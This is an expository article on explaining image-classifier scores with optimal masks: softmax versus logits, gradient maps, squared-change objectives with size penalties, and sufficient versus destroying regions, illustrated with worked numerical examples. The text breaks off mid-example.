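# Optimal input multipliers as explanations of a classifier's score

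## Classifier scores, masks and saliency maps

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a number, or score, for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". A saliency map is a second picture of the same shape that marks the parts of the first that mattered to one of those scores. One of many ways to compute such a map is to treat it as a multiplier, or mask, an array of values, usually between 0 and 1, that dims each pixel of the image or leaves it unchanged. The best multiplier keeps as little of the image as possible while also minimizing the squared change in the score.

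### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour image as an array with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes this array through many layers of arithmetic, using weights learned in training, and outputs one real number per class, called a logit. Most of the experiments in this field use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), so a network trained on it produces 1,000 logits for every image.

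A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no natural unit. Most classifiers therefore finish with the softmax function, which turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class k the formula is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Suppose three classes, cat, dog and fox, have logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, so the predicted class is the same whether we compare logits or probabilities.

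To explain a classifier's output, one first chooses a target class. Its score for an input x, written f(x), can be either the logit or the softmax probability, and the choice affects the explanation. Suppose a change to the picture lowers the dog logit from 2 to 0 and leaves the other logits unchanged, including the cat logit at 4. The cat probability rises from 0.844 to 0.936, although the cat logit has not changed. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that maximise a class score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they preferred logits because an optimiser can increase a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes.

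Logits have their own weakness. Adding 10 to all three in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(10) cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every logit can make the logits depend on the pixels in almost any way without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. A small alteration makes the logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer, which radically changes a heat map computed from the logits but not the probabilities.

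Probabilities barely respond to changes in the logits when the classifier is confident. The slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.13 for the cat above and about 0.001 once p reaches 0.999, so methods that rely on slopes have little signal to use. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, therefore recommended logits, but with the average over the classes subtracted from each weight of the final layer, which removes any contribution common to all classes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities but make an exception for methods prone to vanishing slopes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) described the choice as still debated. Experiments have not settled it either. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark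 for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods that weight the feature maps of a late layer did better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path of inputs did better with logits.

The same problem affects changes in the logits as well as their slopes. If hiding half the picture lowers the cat logit by 3, the drop may be specific to the cat class or common to every class, and we cannot tell which from that logit alone. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise anyone who tests a map by altering pixels to measure the change in probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

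### Explaining one score

Accuracy does not reliably show which features a classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting only the snow. One remedy is to collect pictures of snow without bears and of bears without snow. The other is to take an ordinary picture of a bear in snow and work out which pixels the "polar bear" score depends on.

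Explaining a score is that second remedy. It means holding the model, the picture and the class fixed, and accounting for the single number f(x) in terms of the elements of x. The class need not be the one with the highest score, so one can also ask why "seal" got 0.2.

An attribution gives each input element a value for how much it matters to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as a vector with one entry per input feature, giving that feature's signed contribution. For an image, the vector becomes a saliency map or heat map when it is arranged in the image's shape and coloured. Many writers use "attribution", "saliency map" and "heat map" interchangeably. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found that such maps were enough for users to identify biases in simple settings but were of little use to them in complex ones.

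### The gradient map and gradient times input

The cheapest attribution comes from calculus. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when input element i changes slightly and everything else stays put. The gradient map takes its size:

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

Simonyan and colleagues computed this gradient with a single backward pass through the network and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. When used to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the maps had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but it was trained on object locations, while the network behind the maps was trained only on class labels. So the gradient carries information about where the object is, but it is noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still warns. *SmoothGrad* (2017) calls its agreement with the regions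 a person would pick out "rough at best".

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the element it belongs to:

Gᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Shrikumar and colleagues interpret this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. With the sign as written, Gᵢ estimates how much the score would fall if element i alone were set to zero.

An example with two features shows how the gradient map differs from gradient times input. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, and let the input be (0.1, 0.9), so the score is 1.2. The gradient map is (3, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient times input is (0.3, 0.9), which ranks the second higher. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the score by 0.3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9, the same values as gradient times input.

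Simonyan and colleagues began from such a linear score and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that the gradient of a linear score is the same for every input, here (3, 1), so it describes the classifier and carries no information about a particular picture. Their objection is sound if we want to know what this picture contributed, but the gradient does correctly show where a small change would move the score most.

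Gradient times input is exact for a linear score but can be badly wrong for others. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network that outputs 0.1 when its two inputs are both −1 and would output 0.5 if both were zero. The inputs affect the output only through a rectifier, which gives zero for every negative signal. Its signal is negative at (−1, −1), so both derivatives are zero there. Both attributions are therefore zero, although the inputs account for the whole difference between 0.1 and 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a similar example with a single variable, in which a function rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. The gradient is zero on the level part, so the variable's attribution there is zero despite the rise.

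Interactions cause a different error, because a list of the features' individual effects leaves out their joint effects. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), gradient times input is 1 for each feature, and setting either one to 0 lowers the score by 1. Setting both to 0 also lowers it by 1, although the two attributions sum to 2.

### Multiplying an image by a mask

A mask m is an array of the input's size that acts on the image by element-by-element multiplication, written x ⊙ m: the first entry of x times the first entry of m, the second times the second, and so on. For a colour image one mask value usually serves all three channels of a pixel. Here is a grey image of 2 by 2 pixels with a binary mask, whose entries are all 0 or 1:

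```
     x               m             x ⊙ m
 0.9   0.2         1   0         0.9   0
 0.6   0.1         1   0         0.6   0
```

The mask keeps the left column and removes the right column. A soft mask can also take values between 0 and 1. If its top row is 1 and 0 and its bottom row is 0.5 and 0, the product has 0.9 and 0 in the top row and 0.3 and 0 in the bottom row, so the lower left pixel keeps half its brightness. Soft values are practical because a computer can adjust them in small steps, which it cannot do with values that must be either 0 or 1. They are also harder to interpret, because a pixel at half brightness is neither fully kept nor fully removed.

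A pixel set to zero is black if the network takes raw brightness values, and the average colour of the training images if the network takes data centred at zero, as the network of Simonyan and colleagues does. Many methods replace masked pixels with something else, such as a blurred copy of the picture.

An example classifier scores the tiny image by adding its two left-hand pixels and capping the result at 1. On the full image the sum is 1.5, so the score is 1.

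| What the mask keeps | Masked image (top row / bottom row) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9, 0.2 / 0.6, 0.1 | 1 |
| Left column | 0.9, 0 / 0.6, 0 | 1 |
| Left column, lower pixel at half strength | 0.9, 0 / 0.3, 0 | 1 |
| Upper left pixel only | 0.9, 0 / 0, 0 | 0.9 |
| Lower left pixel only | 0, 0 / 0.6, 0 | 0.6 |
| Right column | 0, 0.2 / 0, 0.1 | 0 |

The gradient map of the full image is zero at all four pixels because the score is at its maximum and a slight change to any pixel leaves it there. Gradient times input is therefore also zero at every pixel. Unlike the gradient map, the masks show that the left column is enough for the full score, the upper left pixel alone is nearly enough, and the right column contributes nothing.

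Fong and Vedaldi showed an exact link between the two kinds of map by differentiating f(x ⊙ m) with respect to the mask at the point where every mask value is 1. The derivative for pixel i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, or gradient times input. That attribution therefore describes how the score starts to change as a single pixel is dimmed, while a mask can dim many pixels at once and by larger amounts.

### Why researchers turned to masks

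The main attraction of a mask is that anyone can check it. A mask comes with a claim about a particular altered image, for instance that the classifier still scores it as a truck, and one run of the model shows whether the claim is true. A gradient map can also be true or false, but only about the effect of very small changes to the image, which people seldom want to know. They read a bright region as the evidence for the class, and the gradient does not guarantee that reading.

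Fong and Vedaldi tested such maps by editing images and checking how the classifier's score changed. Their deletion masks look for a small region whose removal lowers the score, with blurring used to remove it. On a picture of a truck, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered it sharply. On a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon, although one would have expected the jar full of sauce. They blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They guessed that the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars, and a look at some of those pictures seemed to support this. These are single images, and blurring an object is not quite the same as removing it, but in both cases the model's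 output could have proved the map wrong.

Dabkowski and Gal applied the same test to what a mask keeps. In one of their examples, the mask keeps a piece of a seal's face with whiskers, so small that a person would struggle to name the animal, yet the classifier still labels it a seal with more than 90% confidence. To guard against masks whose fine pattern fools the network, they also proposed cutting out the tightest rectangle around the kept region, enlarging it to full size and running the classifier on that. A region that passes shows which part of the original picture the model needs to produce its score.

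## The definition and its squared objective

For a given classifier, image and target class, the original score f(x) is a constant, and each mask m gives a new score, f(x ⊙ m). The optimal multiplier is the mask whose score comes closest to the original, with the squared output change as the measure of closeness:

minimise (f(x) − f(x ⊙ m))² over m.

Squaring gives a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 the same penalty of 4. It also penalizes small changes very little, since a change of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Both properties affect which mask is optimal.

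The formula is incomplete on its own. A mask that keeps the whole image leaves the score unchanged, so it minimises the squared objective without explaining the score. A usable definition also needs a penalty on the size of the mask and limits on its entries.

### Published versions

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, came close to writing this definition down. They call a set of pixels relevant if fixing those pixels nearly determines the score, whatever the rest of the image contains. In the soft version of their method, the mask has entries between 0 and 1 and minimises half the expected squared change in the score plus λ times the sum of the entries. The word "expected" is there because they fill the removed parts with random values and average over them. If the fill is always zero, there is nothing to average,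 and their formula becomes

½ (f(x) − f(x ⊙ m))² + λ Σ mᵢ.

This is the squared objective with a size penalty. Doubling the whole expression doesn't change the best mask, so the factor ½ matters only for the choice of λ. The term "rate-distortion" comes from the theory of lossy compression. Macdonald and colleagues treat the kept pixels as a compressed description of the image and the squared change as the error in reconstructing the score from it.

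The optimal multiplier is implicit in a family of later mask methods, most of which change at least one part of its definition. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) keeps the expected squared change but fixes the size of the mask in advance instead of penalising it. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) leaves the measure of change open and gives the plain, unsquared distance as an example. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, still minimise a squared difference, either in a class probability or in a longer list of numbers from inside the network. Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019), in *NeuroMask*, run two copies of a classifier, one on the image and the other on the image multiplied pixel by pixel by a mask. They adjust the mask to keep the two outputs close, but measure closeness with cross-entropy, a logarithmic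 loss, instead of a square.

A method can optimise a change to the image without using a multiplier. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) lowers the logit of a class by taking up to 500 small gradient steps on the image itself. Its map is the size of the total change at each pixel, smoothed with a blur. Because this change is added to the image, a black pixel can receive a high value in the map, whereas multiplying a black pixel by any mask value leaves it black.

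### Keeping everything is always a perfect answer

If every entry of m is 1, then x ⊙ m equals x, so the squared change is 0 for any classifier and image. No mask can give a smaller value, because a square is never negative.

Usually many other masks do equally well, because a mask for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 entries and a perfect mask has to satisfy only one equation, f(x ⊙ m) = f(x). For example, suppose the score is a sum of contributions from four features, and for this input A contributes 4, B contributes 2, C contributes 1 and D contributes −1, for a score of 6. The linear score of Simonyan and colleagues also has a constant term, but it cancels in the difference between the original and masked scores.

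A mask entry scales the contribution of its feature, so a perfect mask needs

4m_A + 2m_B + m_C − m_D = 6.

Four of the solutions with entries between 0 and 1, in the order A, B, C, D, are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0.5, 1, 0) and (0.75, 1, 1, 0). Every weighted average of these four is also a solution. In a perfect mask, C and D can each have any value from 0 to 1, so we can't learn anything about either from the squared change alone.

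Having more unknowns than equations does not prove that there are many solutions. Without D, the contributions 4, 2 and 1 add up to 7, and only the full mask reaches 7 with entries no larger than 1. With D, as in the example above, there are many solutions because positive and negative contributions can cancel. There can also be many solutions where the score is flat, as with the capped score of the earlier 2 by 2 image, where dimming the lower left pixel by half made no difference. Pixels whose value is zero add more solutions, since their mask entries do not affect the masked image.

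In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) wrote a general formula that covers many mask methods. It includes a term that depends only on the mask, which they use to rule out trivial solutions such as masking the entire image. They also scored a mask that keeps everything, as a baseline for finding objects in ImageNet pictures. On F1, a measure of overlap with boxes drawn around the objects, this baseline reached 59.8, while the best of their trained mask generators reached 64.7 on the same images. The baseline probably scored this well because the objects fill much of the frame in many ImageNet pictures. The gap was wider on localisation error, at 50.9% against 33.2%. So a map that contains no information about the classifier can still score well on a test of overlap with the object.

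Even short of the full mask, Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, observe that a search for the single best mask tends towards large masks, which do little to separate more important regions from less important ones. The size of the mask therefore has to be part of the definition:

minimise (f(x) − f(x ⊙ m))² + λ Σ mᵢ, with every mᵢ between 0 and 1.

The penalty increases by its weight λ for each pixel kept at full strength. A fixed limit on the sum of the entries can replace the penalty.

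### The linear example worked in full

When λ is 1 and the contributions are again 4, 2, 1 and −1, the objective for a mask is its squared change plus the sum of its entries.

| Mask (A, B, C, D) | Masked score | Squared change | Sum of entries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
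| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0.875, 0, 0) | 5.75 | 0.0625 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |

The last row is the optimum. To see why, call the gap between the original and the masked score the shortfall, r. Raising the mask entry of a feature with contribution c by a small amount t closes the gap by ct, which lowers the squared change by about 2rct. It also adds λt to the size penalty. The increase pays for itself when 2rc is greater than λ, or

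c > λ / (2r).

The optimal mask follows a threshold rule. Every feature whose contribution is above the threshold has mask value 1, and every feature whose contribution is below it has 0. Only a feature whose contribution equals the threshold can have a value in between.

With an empty mask, the shortfall is 6 and the threshold is 1/12. A contributes 4, well above the threshold, so it is worth keeping. With A at full strength, the shortfall is 2 and the threshold is 0.25, so B, which contributes 2, is also worth keeping. As B's mask value increases, the shortfall shrinks and the threshold rises, reaching B's contribution of 2 when the shortfall is 0.25. The masked score is then 5.75, of which B supplies 1.75, so B's mask value is 1.75 / 2 = 0.875.

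C and D both fall below the threshold of 2. Raising C from 0 to 0.1 would lower the squared change from 0.0625 to 0.0225, a reduction of 0.04, but would add 0.1 to the size term. Raising D to 0.1 would increase the squared change to 0.1225 and also add 0.1 to the size term. Both therefore get 0, so the mask alone doesn't show that C is evidence for the class and D is evidence against it.

C's mask value stays at 0 for any λ above 0, because A and B can together supply the full score of 6. This depends on D. If we delete D, the score rises to 7, which is 1 more than A and B can supply. With λ at 1, the best mask for the three remaining features is then (1, 1, 0.5). C contributes 1 in both cases, but its mask value is 0 with D and 0.5 without it. A feature's mask value depends on which other features can supply the same part of the score, so we cannot read it as the size of the feature's contribution.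 The mask values of A and B with D present also show this, since they are nearly equal, at 1 and 0.875, although A contributes twice as much as B.

The fraction 0.875 comes from squaring the distance between the scores. Near a perfect match, the square is so flat that recovering the last 0.25 of the score would reduce the squared distance by less than it would increase the size penalty. If the objective used the distance itself, the best mask would be (1, 1, 0, 0), which has no shortfall.

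A size penalty also does not guarantee a single answer. If the contributions are instead 4, 2, 2 and −2, which again add up to 6, A still gets 1, but B and C are now both on the threshold, so any split of 0.875 between them gives the same objective value. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) notes that the penalised problem need not be convex, meaning its objective need not be shaped like a single bowl, so the solution might not be unique. For example, if the score is the larger of two equal features, keeping either one alone is optimal, and any mask that keeps part of both is worse. A published map of that input would show one feature and leave out another that is just as good.

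### Why the entries need limits

Removing the upper limit of 1 changes the answer. If we keep only A in the original example and scale it by a number a, the objective is (6 − 4a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 1.46875. The masked score is then 5.875 and the objective is about 1.48, below the 1.9375 of the best mask within the limits.

So without an upper limit, the optimum drops B, which supplies a third of the score, and amplifies A to compensate. In a linear score, the whole mask goes to the feature with the largest contribution per unit of mask. The result no longer describes evidence in the image, because A never contributed 5.875. In real pictures, amplification can also push pixels outside the range of any photograph, to values the classifier was not trained on. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.9 multiplied by 1.47 has a brightness of 1.32.

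The lower limit is just as necessary. If D's mask value could be negative, its contribution would change sign and count in favour of the class, and its entry would also reduce the sum in the penalty. Setting m_D to −t and m_A to 1.5 − t/4 keeps the score at 6 for every t, but the sum of the entries falls without bound as t grows, so the problem has no minimum.

### Changing the score least and lowering it least

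The squared objective penalises any change in the score, including an increase. People often describe a preservation mask as one that lowers the score as little as possible, which is equivalent only if no mask can raise the score. In the linear example, (1, 1, 1, 0) removes the evidence against the class and raises the score from 6 to 7. The squared change is 1. A signed objective minimises the drop f(x) − f(x ⊙ m) without squaring it, so the drop is −1 and the mask is treated as an improvement on the full image. Under the signed objective, a feature is kept only if its contribution exceeds the penalty weight λ, so (1, 1, 1, 0) is the best mask for any λ below 1.

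Many mask methods are signed in this sense. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) combines feature maps from one layer of the network into a mask, multiplies the mask with the image, and chooses the combination that maximises the class score. This objective does not use the original score. NeuroMask runs one copy of the classifier on the full image and another on the masked image, but it uses the first only to identify the top class. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the second copy gives to that class. If the classifier gave the original image a probability of 0.6, the full mask has a loss of 0.51 rather than zero, and a mask that raises the probability to 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

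The better objective depends on what needs explaining. If the question is where the evidence for a class lies, a mask that raises the score by hiding a distraction is a good answer, and the objective need not penalize it. If the question is why the score was 6 and not 7, the explanation must include whatever lowered the score, and only an objective that penalizes increases favors keeping those parts of the input.

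The squared objective does not reliably keep evidence against the class in the mask. Suppose one feature contributes 5 and another −3, so the score is 2, and let λ be 1. If mask values must be 0 or 1, the best mask keeps both features, with an objective of 2. Keeping only the positive feature overshoots the score by 3 and raises the objective to 10, and keeping neither gives 4, so the square forces the negative feature into the mask. If soft values are allowed, removing the negative feature and scaling the positive one to 0.38 gives a score of 1.9 and lowers the objective to 0.39. This mask omits the evidence against the class and shows the strongest evidence for it at little more than a third of full strength. A low value in a soft mask can therefore mean that a pixel has more evidence than is needed to reproduce the score.

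### Squared logits and squared probabilities

The choice between the logit and the softmax probability already matters for gradients, and it matters more after squaring. With two classes, the target's probability depends only on the margin, which is the target logit minus the other logit: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). Suppose a mask lowers the target logit by 5 and leaves the other unchanged. If the margin falls from 10 to 5, the squared change in the logit is 25, and the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.99331, a squared change of about 0.00004. If the margin falls from 5 to 0, the squared change in the logit is again 25, but the probability falls from 0.99331 to 0.5, a squared change of about 0.24, which is more than 5,000 times as large.

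An optimal multiplier for the logit therefore has to preserve all of the classifier's confidence, while one for the probability can give up most of the confidence that makes no visible difference to the classifier's answer. If the score of 6 in the linear example is a two-class margin, keeping only A leaves a margin of 4 and lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, a squared change of 0.00024. Unless the penalty for keeping a feature is of that order or lower, B's multiplier is zero, whereas under the squared logit it was 0.875.

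The penalty weight λ has to match the scale of the score, so its value is meaningful only when the score is specified. The best mask cannot have a higher objective value than the empty mask, which has no size penalty, so λ times the sum of the best mask's entries is at most (f(x) − f(0))², where f(0) is the score of an image of zeros. For a probability, this bound is never more than 1, so a mask that keeps 5% of 50,176 pixels (about 2,509) can be optimal only if λ is below roughly 0.0004. If λ is 1 and the linear example is read as a margin, the best mask for the probability is empty. For logits, doubling the score quadruples the squared change, so λ must also quadruple to give the same mask.

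Published methods differ in which score they use as f. Sarpong and Commey use the logit, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) also computes the gradient map from the logit. Macdonald and colleagues assume a score between 0 and 1, and Trędowicz and colleagues use the probability when they explain a class.

Since a probability also depends on the logits of other classes, its mask may have to keep evidence for them. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a fox, hiding the cat lowers its logit from 4 to 0 and raises the dog probability from 0.114 to 0.665, a squared change of 0.30. To keep the dog probability at 0.114, a mask must keep enough of the cat, so a map for "dog" may highlight the cat. This correctly explains why the dog probability was low, but a viewer who expects to see evidence for a dog will misread it. The squared difference in logits avoids this problem. A constant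 added to every logit also cancels in the difference, but a shift that varies with the image can still distort it.

### The slope at the full image

Most methods find a soft mask by following the gradient of the cost. Leave out the size penalty for a moment and write L(m) for the squared change. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to one mask entry is

∂L/∂mᵢ = −2 · (f(x) − f(x ⊙ m)) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

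where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the derivative of the score at the masked image. If one mask value serves all three colour channels of a pixel, the last two factors become a sum over the channels.

At m = 1 the bracket is zero, so every derivative is zero. Without the size penalty, an optimiser that starts from the full image does not move. The penalty adds the same number, λ, to every derivative, so the first step dims all pixels equally, whatever the image. The second step is the first to depend on the image. In the linear example, suppose the first step lowers every entry to 0.9. The masked score is then 5.4, the shortfall is 0.6, and the derivatives of the total cost for A, B, C and D are −3.8, −1.4, −0.2 and 2.2. The next step therefore raises A strongly, B less and C slightly, and lowers D.

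At the full image, the slope of the signed drop is gradient times input with the sign reversed, so, unlike with the squared objective, the pixels differ from the first step on. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper, Fong and Vedaldi report that they tried starting their deletion masks from random values and from masks set entirely to 0, 0.5 or 1. They chose a circle in the middle of the image that covers the object well enough to suppress the target score, because it worked best for their objective, which has no square. For the squared objective, a start that has already changed the score also makes the bracket nonzero.

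Close to the full image, the squared change has a simple form. Write Gᵢ for gradient times input at pixel i, computed on the original image. Dimming each pixel by a small amount 1 − mᵢ lowers the score by approximately the sum of (1 − mᵢ)Gᵢ, so

L(m) ≈ (Σ (1 − mᵢ) Gᵢ)².

The loss depends on the pixels only through this one sum. In the linear example, where the formula is exact, dimming C and D by equal amounts leaves the loss unchanged because their effects cancel. So does dimming A by 0.1 and D by 0.4, even though A is the strongest evidence for the class. For a mask of 50,176 entries, the approximate loss curves upwards in only one direction away from 1 and is flat in the 50,175 directions at right angles to it. Without a size penalty, masks that differ only along the flat directions have the same approximate loss. With a penalty, an optimiser gains most by dimming combinations of pixels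 whose effects cancel, which need not be the pixels with the smallest contributions.

For an empty mask, the same approximation becomes f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ Gᵢ. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) introduces gradient times input with this formula. The approximation can be very inaccurate this far from x, as it is for the capped score of the 2 by 2 image.

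## Keeping evidence, removing evidence and measuring sensitivity

A preservation mask marks a part of the input that is sufficient to keep the score high. People also read such masks as showing which parts are necessary for the score, where the score is most sensitive, or how much each pixel contributes. These properties can differ completely, even in a function of two features.

### Two regions and two small functions

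Dabkowski and Gal defined a salient region in two ways. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. A deletion mask is used to find a destroying region. The optimal multiplier is used to find a sufficient one, although it has to reproduce the original score rather than just any confident score.

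Take two features with values between 0 and 1, and two scores:

OR: f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

AND: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

With two features that are each 0 or 1, the OR score is 1 when at least one feature is 1, and the AND score is 1 only when both are. At the input (1, 1), both scores are 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Features kept | OR score | AND score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
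| Either one alone | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For OR, either feature alone is enough to keep the score, so destroying it requires removing both. AND needs both features to keep the score, and removing either one destroys it. Removing a set of features from OR lowers its score by exactly the amount that AND scores when only that set is kept.

With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the best soft mask for OR under the squared objective sets one feature to 0.95 and the other to 0. For AND, it sets both to about 0.97. The OR mask could equally have kept the other feature, as when the score is the maximum of two equal features, so a pixel that is dark in the mask may hold the same evidence as one that was kept.

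The seal photograph that Dabkowski and Gal used behaves like OR. Its smallest sufficient region shows only one seal, but its destroying region is larger and stronger because the evidence for every seal has to be removed.

### One objective for both regions

Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single mask that works both ways, so that the kept part is sufficient and its removal is destructive. Their objective, which they also used to train a network that outputs masks directly, has four terms:

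λ₁ TV(m) + λ₂ AV(m) − log f(Φ(x, m)) + λ₃ f(Φ(x, 1 − m))^λ₄

In this formula, f is the softmax probability of the class, and Φ(x, m) = x ⊙ m + a ⊙ (1 − m) is the image with its masked part replaced by an alternative image a, such as a blurred copy. For ImageNet they set the four constants to 10, 0.001, 5 and 0.3.

TV, the total variation, is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries, so it penalises ragged masks. AV is the average of the mask entries, so it penalises large masks, but very lightly. A mask that keeps the whole image receives a penalty of 0.001.

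The third term rewards sufficiency by being smaller when the kept part alone gets a higher probability. It is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask is optimized without this term.

The last term uses the inverse mask, 1 − m, and penalises any class probability that remains after the salient region is removed. The exponent matters when that probability is already low. Lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the term from 1.26 to 0.32, whereas with an exponent of 1 the reduction would be only about 0.05. The optimisation therefore continues to remove the last traces of the class.

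Without the smoothness term, and with zero as the replacement, the combined objective picks the mask (1, 1) for both small functions. For OR, keeping a single feature satisfies the third term, but the other feature remains in the inverse mask, which adds a penalty of 5. For AND, keeping a single feature gives a score of 0, whose negative logarithm is infinite. The combined mask thus finds every feature that takes part, which neither region does for both functions. But OR and AND get the same map, so a viewer cannot tell whether the two features are alternatives or depend on each other.

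### Sufficiency against every value, or against one replacement

Logicians who study classifiers describe this exchange in a general form. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values, when fixed, guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the class while all other features stay fixed. A set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, so it need not be the smallest such set.

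Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. On the input (1, 0, 0) it outputs 0. The only abductive explanation is {x₂, x₃}, since the output stays at 0 as long as both are 0. Changing either x₂ or x₃ alone flips the output, so {x₂} and {x₃} are the contrastive explanations.

The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this from an older result about contradictory logical formulas. It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes, that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. A complete list of the minimal sets to keep would therefore contain the same features as a complete list of the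 minimal sets to remove.

This result does not extend to image masks, because a mask tests only one replacement for the missing pixels, not every possible value. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a picture that ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, labels "ladybug", even when all but a small set of its pixels are masked. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same picture (the paper gives both numbers) to that set changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

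Removing pixels outside a sufficient set can therefore change the label. If everything in the full picture is masked except the sufficient set and those few extra pixels, the ladybug label disappears, even though the sufficient set is untouched. The set was sufficient only with the rest of the picture blanked out, so whether certain pixels are "enough" for a class always depends on what surrounds them.

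ResNet50 labels another of their pictures "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set keeps the label, but with a confidence of 0.04, a squared change of 0.31. A larger set, which is both sufficient and necessary for the label, reaches 0.757. To get back to 0.6, their search had to keep 82% of the image. The pixels added in that last step lower the confidence, even though the network also labels them "wash basin" when given them alone. An explanation of the class can therefore be tiny, while an explanation of the exact score, which the squared objective requires, can cover most of the picture.

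A guarantee that holds for every value of the unfixed features is possible in a simpler setting. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, work with the neurons just before a network's final linear layer and assume that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. The score is linear in these values, so the worst case is easy to compute. Suppose four neurons have the value 1 and add 4, 2, 1 and −1 to the margin over a rival class. If we fix only the first, the margin is lowest when the other two helpful neurons drop to 0 and the harmful one stays at 1. That margin is 3, which is still positive, so fixing the first neuron guarantees a win over that rival. A mask that sets the other three to zero would give a margin of 4, because it also removes the harmful neuron.

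Hoarau and colleagues then trace the selected neurons back to the pixels with gradient-based methods to produce a heat map. The guarantee covers the neurons but not the highlighted pixels, which come from ordinary attribution.

### A large gradient implies neither

The gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0) for OR and (1, 1) for AND. Yet either feature alone is enough to keep the full score for OR, while neither is enough for AND. A feature can therefore be sufficient when its gradient is zero and insufficient when its gradient is large.

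The AND features are at least necessary, but a large gradient does not guarantee that either. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁)

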